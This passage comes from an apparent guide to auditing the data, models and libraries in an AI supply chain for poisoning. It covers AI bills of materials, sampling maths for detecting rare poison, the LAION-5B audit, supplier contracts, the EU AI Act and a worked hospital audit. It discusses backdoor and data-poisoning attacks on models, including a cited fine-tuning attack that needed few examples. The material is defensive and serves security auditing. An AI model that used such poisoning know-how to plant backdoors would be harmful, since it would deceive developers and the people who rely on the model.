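| 7. Decide, record and sign | Who accepts the remaining risk? | A signed record of the findings, with the hash of every file | Nobody with authority is willing to sign |
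| 8. Repeat at each update | What has changed? | A comparison of the old and new versions | A change that the supplier can't explain |

The organisation should set its limits, such as the highest acceptable error rate, before it sees any results. People who have spent a month on a dataset will be tempted to accept an error rate they would have rejected at the start.

### Listing components and finding out who controls them

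A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the libraries in a system, with their versions. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) also covers models and datasets. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to require both from suppliers and to keep their own up to date.

A tool can produce an SBOM from a lock file in seconds. Datasets and models are easier to overlook, because a program may download them while it runs without listing them in a lock file. Staff can find them by running the training program on a machine that logs every connection the program makes and every file it opens. The list should also include tools that never become part of the product, since attackers got into LiteLLM through its security scanner.

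Control of a component often passes to people who did not make it. For example, when a domain linked in a web dataset lapses, whoever registers it next decides what later users download from it. Suppliers also subcontract work, so the Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to identify subcontractors. A hospital that asks its annotation firm who labels its X-rays may learn that another company labels some of them.

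### Reading datasheets and bills of materials

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed that every dataset should come with a document answering standard questions about why its makers created it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. The answers on collection, labelling and maintenance are the most useful for a security audit, because they give names, dates and methods that an auditor can check. But the makers write the datasheet themselves, so a malicious maker could write a convincing but false one.

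Dataset hosting sites can be unreliable about the data they list. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Shayne Longpre and colleagues traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins and compared the licences with those shown on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence in more than 70% of cases and had error rates above 50%. A wrong licence is a legal problem rather than a sign of poisoning, but it leaves an auditor with little reason to trust the same page about who collected the data.

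AIBOMs have similar gaps. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used a free tool to generate AIBOMs for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool scores each AIBOM out of 100 for completeness. The average score was 54, and the highest was 68.7.

| Information | Share of AIBOMs that contain it |
|---|---|
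| Name and version of the model | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Link to a source-code repository | 59% |
| Any training dataset | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Assessment of safety risks | 10% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |

Almost every file had something in the description field, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text. A program that checks only whether fields are filled in would have passed nearly all the files.

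The tool may have caused some of the gaps. The field for intended use was empty in all 97,940 files, although many publishers describe intended uses on their model pages. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. The figures therefore show what a buyer gets from an automatically generated AIBOM, and somewhat understate what publishers have disclosed. An auditor who finds an empty field should check the model's own page before rejecting the model.

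A high documentation score doesn't show that a model is genuine, because a copy from an unknown account can also earn one. Many of the 269 models that shared the top score were redistributed or compressed versions of well-known models such as Llama and Gemma.

An AIBOM is stronger evidence when software writes it during training. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which records the datasets, the computing environment and the hashes of the files, then signs the result. An auditor can compare those hashes with the actual files to check which version of a dataset the developer used, which the dataset's name alone doesn't show.

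### Quarantine, code and known flaws

An auditor can reject a component based on its documents alone, but must test the files before accepting it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping outside data on dedicated, isolated systems, scanning it there for malicious content and poisoning, and moving it to internal systems only after it passes. A model should go through the same process, and the auditor should log everything it does while loading and responding to test inputs.

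It is better to keep one encrypted copy of suspicious data in quarantine, along with its hashes and out of reach of any training program, than to delete it all at once. The organisation may later need this evidence to show a supplier what was wrong or to search other datasets for copies. This departs from the NSA's advice, which is not to store suspicious data.

For libraries, staff compare the SBOM with a public database of known flaws. This would have caught the serious flaw in LiteLLM 1.82.6 once the maintainers had published it, but not the malicious releases in their first hours, because a database lists only what someone has already found. A waiting period for new releases covers that risk.

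Hospital staff cannot read all the code in PyTorch, so reviewers should concentrate on code that few other people examine, such as a loading script that came with a model, a small package with one maintainer, or the hospital's own preprocessing and loss calculation. Popular libraries can also be compromised, but a user reported the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 within hours, and a malicious script with 50 users is unlikely to be reported that quickly.

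The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that the effectiveness of AI security tools can be hard to verify and tells users to assess it themselves. One way is to plant known problems in the data. For example, the hospital could put a harmless mark on 100 copies of its own X-rays, give them wrong labels, mix them into a quarantined dataset and run its checks. If the checks find 60, they probably catch between 50% and 70% of poison of that kind. The result doesn't show how well the checks catch other kinds, and staff must remove the test images afterwards.

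### How much a random sample can find

Suppose a dataset has N items, k of them are bad, and an auditor examines n items chosen at random. The chance of missing every bad item is about:

P(miss) ≈ (1 − k/N)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs roughly three times N/k items.

| Share of items that are bad | Sample needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
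| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.00025% (250 in 100 million) | About 1.2 million |

An auditor who checks a random sample of 300 items learns as much about the error rate of 100 million documents as about that of 6,000 X-rays, because the size of a dataset hardly matters when it is much larger than the sample. If none of the 300 is bad, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. Random checks are therefore very good for finding common errors, such as careless labels, misaligned columns or pictures replaced by advertisements.

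They are a hopeless way to find rare poison. At one minute per document, reading 1.2 million documents would take one person about ten years. A language model could read them much faster, or even read the whole corpus, but the reader must also recognise the poison. If the reader recognises only a fraction r of the bad items it sees, the formula becomes:

P(miss) ≈ (1 − r × k/N)ⁿ

A reader who recognises only one in ten poisoned documents would need to check 12 million documents instead of 1.2 million. With clean-label poison, the reader may recognise almost none, and then no practical sample would be large enough.

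Auditors can check fewer documents by sampling more heavily from risky sources. Suppose all 250 poisoned documents came from pages with open comment sections, which make up a million of the 100 million documents. One document in 4,000 from that source is then poisoned, and a sample of about 12,000 from it has a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling from the whole dataset would take about 100 times as many documents to reach the same chance. But a sample from one source finds nothing if the poison came from somewhere else, so part of the sample should still be drawn at random from the whole dataset. That part also gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate.

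Sources deserve extra attention if strangers can add to them, if they are new or have recently changed owners, or if their content has a large effect on the model. Fine-tuning data can have such an effect: 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for Souly and colleagues' attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### What a targeted search found in LAION-5B

The best-known audit of a web dataset succeeded because it targeted suspect entries instead of relying on random samples. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a search of LAION-5B for child sexual abuse images. He concentrated on entries that an automatic classifier had already scored as probably unsafe, and used software to compare those pictures with fingerprints of known abuse images. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations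 confirmed about 1,000 of them.

LAION-5B lists about 5.85 billion images, so that is about one suspected entry in 1.8 million. An auditor would have needed a random sample of some 5.4 million images for a 95% chance of including at least one. Thiel's count was also a minimum, because many links no longer worked and fingerprints match only images that someone has already catalogued.

LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that it found by matching its list against information from child-protection organisations. The new version doesn't change copies already downloaded or models already trained. Only developers who had recorded which version they used could easily tell whether they were affected, and they could compare the old and new lists to find the entries to delete.

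Although nobody seems to have put the images in LAION-5B to poison a model, the audit shows what is needed to find a few thousand bad items among billions. Thiel knew what he was looking for, had a reference list to compare with, and could narrow the search. A developer looking for an unknown trigger has none of these advantages.

### Questions for suppliers and rights to check the answers

The Australian Cyber Security Centre offers questions to put to suppliers, for example, "How do you ensure your training data has not been maliciously tampered with?" A supplier can answer this with a page of reassuring generalities. Requests for specific records are harder to evade:

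- Which sources went into this version, and on what dates did you collect them?
- Who could change the data between collection and delivery, including subcontractors?
- For each label, who assigned it, when and with what tool?
- Did another model generate or rewrite any of the data? If so, which one, and with what instructions?
- What have you removed from earlier versions, and why?
- When did you last have a security breach, and how do you know that nobody changed the data?

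The hospital can test some of the answers. If the firm says two people labelled every X-ray, it should be able to produce both sets of labels for 20 images the hospital picks. If it can't, that is more worrying than a vague answer, because many honest suppliers are bad at filling in questionnaires.

A contract should give the hospital the right to make such requests after it has paid. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that contracts grant audit rights, divide security responsibilities and restrict what the supplier may do with the customer's data. It also says suppliers should report incidents when they discover them. An audit right is of little use if the supplier has deleted its logs, so the contract should specify how long the supplier must keep them. It should also specify how quickly the supplier must provide them and whether the audit right extends to subcontractors. The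 hospital should be able to reject a delivery if a sample has too many errors, and the contract should require the supplier to correct the labels at its own expense.

Most outside components come without a contract. The maintainers of pydicom have no obligation to the hospital, and neither does a university that publishes a free dataset. The hospital can ask them questions, but it has to check the components itself.

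### What a certifier could know

The certificate that NSA recommends covers only data already known to be compromised. An auditor can judge its value by asking what evidence a supplier could have for each statement it might sign.

| Statement | Can the supplier know it? | Evidence a customer could check |
|---|---|---|
| "The data contains no known compromised data" | It knows whether its own checks found anything or anyone reported a problem | None, unless the supplier describes its checks |
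| "These are all our sources and versions" | Yes, if it kept records during collection | A signed list with hashes |
| "Nobody else changed the data before delivery" | Partly, because an intruder with a stolen key looks like an authorised user | Access logs and a signed copy from each stage |
| "Our checks found this share of planted poison" | Yes, for the kinds of poison it planted | The test report, or a repeat of the test |
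| "The data contains no poison" | No | None |

Even an honest search by a supplier may add little assurance that a dataset is clean. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has planted 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 million. The supplier has people read 100,000 random documents, and they would recognise any poison they saw. They would have a 78% chance of missing all the poison if it were there. If they find nothing, the chance that the corpus is poisoned falls only from 1% to about 0.8%.

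An independent certifier would be less tempted to overlook a problem, but independence would not enable it to read more documents or recognise more kinds of poison. Software certifiers can consult large public databases of known flaws. There is no comparably complete register of poisoned datasets, so the known problems are often only those the supplier knows about.

The wording could even discourage suppliers from looking, because they would have to disclose anything they found. NSA's advice is still worth following if the organisation asks for the checkable statements in the table and requires suppliers to report later discoveries. A supplier's refusal to provide any of these statements is also useful information. A certificate with only the general statement should not replace any step of the audit.

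### What European law requires

The agencies' guidance is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act is binding. Articles 10 and 15 set data and security rules for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, which include medical devices.

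The European Commission's *Article 10* sets out the duties on data as amended in 2026. Providers, the organisations that develop a system and put it into use under their own name, must manage how they collect, label and clean data, where it comes from, and how they identify gaps in it. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The unofficial summary on the same page leaves out "to the best extent possible", which turns the requirement into one that no large dataset could meet. The amendment kept these quality criteria and moved the rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias into a new article.

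The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning and model poisoning attacks. Article 10 doesn't mention attackers, and neither article prescribes hashes, sample sizes, AIBOMs or certificates. An audit like the one above would produce much of the evidence a provider needs, but it would not by itself prove compliance.

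Under Article 25, a provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies it with a model, tool, service or component must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The European Union has now made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The duty doesn't apply to people who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The hospital could therefore rely on Article 25 with its annotation firm, which supplies a service, but not with the maintainers of pydicom. The article doesn't explicitly list datasets, so a hospital that buys one should put its audit rights in the purchase contract.

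If an organisation turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, Article 25 also requires the original provider to share technical documentation and known limitations and to give access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, so the hospital should check for such a statement before choosing a system to build on.

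Most AI medical devices count as high-risk because device law already requires an outside body to assess them, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The rule does not cover some low-risk devices that manufacturers may certify themselves. Device law has separate rules for devices that a hospital makes and uses itself, so a hospital that builds its own classifier needs legal advice about which duties apply.

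The rules for medical devices may change again. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it may limit Articles 10 and 15 in those cases. A separate proposal from December 2025 would exempt medical devices from all but a few provisions of the Act, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Organisations can still safely prepare for the current dates, because device makers would need good records of their training data under almost any version of the rules.

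The high-risk rules apply to systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A hospital that retrains its classifier on a new dataset in 2029 would have to work out whether that is a significant change.

### The hospital's audit

The hospital wants to train its pneumothorax classifier on 6,000 of its own X-rays, labelled by the annotation firm, and is considering adding the 112,000 images in ChestX-ray14. It also needs a pretrained model and some libraries. The findings below are invented, but real organisations have encountered each kind.

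Making the list takes a day. The lock file contains 84 packages. When staff run the training program on a machine that logs network connections, they find that the program also downloads a settings file from a stranger's account. They read the file, save a copy and change the program to use that copy.

Next they establish who controls each component. The ChestX-ray14 copy on the hospital's disk came from a website that resized the images. The staff delete it and download the original files from the US National Institutes of Health. The annotation firm admits that a subcontractor employs five of the 20 people who labelled the X-rays. The hospital asks the firm to include their names in the label records, and the firm agrees.

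Two pretrained models are available. One is slightly more accurate, but it comes as a pickle file with its own loading script, and its AIBOM lists no datasets. The other uses safetensors, runs on a standard library and lists its training data, including ChestX-ray14. The hospital chooses the second model and tests it in quarantine, where it opens no unexpected files and makes no connections.

A radiologist then labels 15 X-rays from each of the 20 annotators, 300 in all, without seeing the firm's labels. The radiologist disagrees at most once with each of 19 annotators, but four times with the other, who labelled four collapsed lungs as healthy. If every annotator had an ordinary error rate of 2%, the chance that at least one of the 20 would make four or more errors would be about 0.4%. This justifies checking all 300 labels that person produced but not accusing them of sabotage, since they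 may have misunderstood the instructions. Because a visible mark could be a trigger, the radiologist also examines 100 images that carry one and are labelled healthy, and finds nothing wrong.

The labels on the public images, from ChestX-ray14, are worse. Software extracted them from written reports, and the radiologist disagrees with 24 labels in a random sample of 300. The true error rate is probably between 5% and 12%, and the hospital had set a limit of 5%. The hospital could pay radiologists to correct the labels, but it leaves ChestX-ray14 out because Bai and colleagues found that 6,000 images were enough to adapt a model. The sample also could not have ruled out poisoning. If 60 of the 112,000 images had carried a trigger, there would have been an 85% chance that the sample included none of them.

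Two of the 84 packages have published security flaws. The program no longer needs one of these packages, and a tested update fixes the other. After training, the hospital tests the classifier on 500 X-rays that two radiologists labelled independently, and scans the classifier for backdoor triggers.

| Component | Main finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital X-rays with the firm's labels | One annotator with many errors | Adopt after correcting that person's 300 labels |
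| ChestX-ray14 | Label errors above the limit | Reject |
| First pretrained model | Unsafe format, own script, no list of datasets | Reject |
| Second pretrained model | Standard format, listed datasets, clean test in quarantine | Adopt, with monitoring |
| 84 packages | Two with known flaws | Adopt 83, one of them updated |

The heads of radiology and IT sign this record and the file hashes. The record also lists what the audit could not settle. The pretrained model learned from ChestX-ray14, so that dataset still influences the classifier. A backdoor in the model, or clean-label poison in the hospital's own images, could have escaped every check. The hospital therefore approves the classifier only as an aid, and a radiologist continues to read every X-ray.

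NSA says that verification is necessary each time new data or user feedback enters a model. The hospital can limit each repeat audit to what has changed. When new labels arrive, it needs to take a new sample from every annotator, and when a library is updated, it needs to compare the old and new lock files. After any change, it also needs to run the classifier on the 500 test images again. A new pretrained model needs the full audit.

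### Priorities for a small team

A start-up with three engineers can't do all this for every component, and it gains most from using fewer of them, because a component it leaves out needs no audit. For the rest, it can take a few precautions that need little time. It can pin packages with hashes, wait a short time before adopting new releases, use model formats that can't run code, and save a hashed copy of each dataset. It should train on a machine that holds no valuable keys.

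The team should spend most of its human effort on checking labels. An expert can check 300 in about five hours, and doing so will probably improve the model even if nobody has attacked it. The next priority is a trusted test set that no supplier has touched. Detailed supplier questionnaires, ensembles and proofs of training can wait until the team buys data that it can't easily replace. In the European Union, small companies may use a simplified form for the technical documentation of high-risk systems.

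### Priorities for a frontier laboratory

A laboratory that trains the largest models has plenty of experts and money but far too much data to check by hand. It would probably benefit most from recording the source and collection date of every document and keeping that record through filtering, paraphrasing and mixing. If a source turns out to be compromised, the laboratory can find which models were trained on it. Without the record, it would have to search trillions of tokens for text that a paraphrasing model may have changed.

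The laboratory's human reviewers should concentrate on post-training data, where a few dozen examples can plant a backdoor and each supplier controls a large share. Web pages need automatic filters, with limits on how much any one site or network of sites can contribute. The laboratory should regularly add harmless test poison at the start of its pipeline and count how much reaches the training set. This tests all the defences together under real conditions, and a sudden rise in the amount getting through after a software update would show that a filter has stopped working.

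A frontier laboratory is also a supplier to everyone who builds on its models. The public can't inspect its training data, so customers depend on what it chooses to disclose. It could publish the results of tests in which it plants poisoned data, keep signed records of which data went into each version of a model, and promise to tell customers when it finds a compromised source. A hospital that builds on its models could use that information in its own audit.
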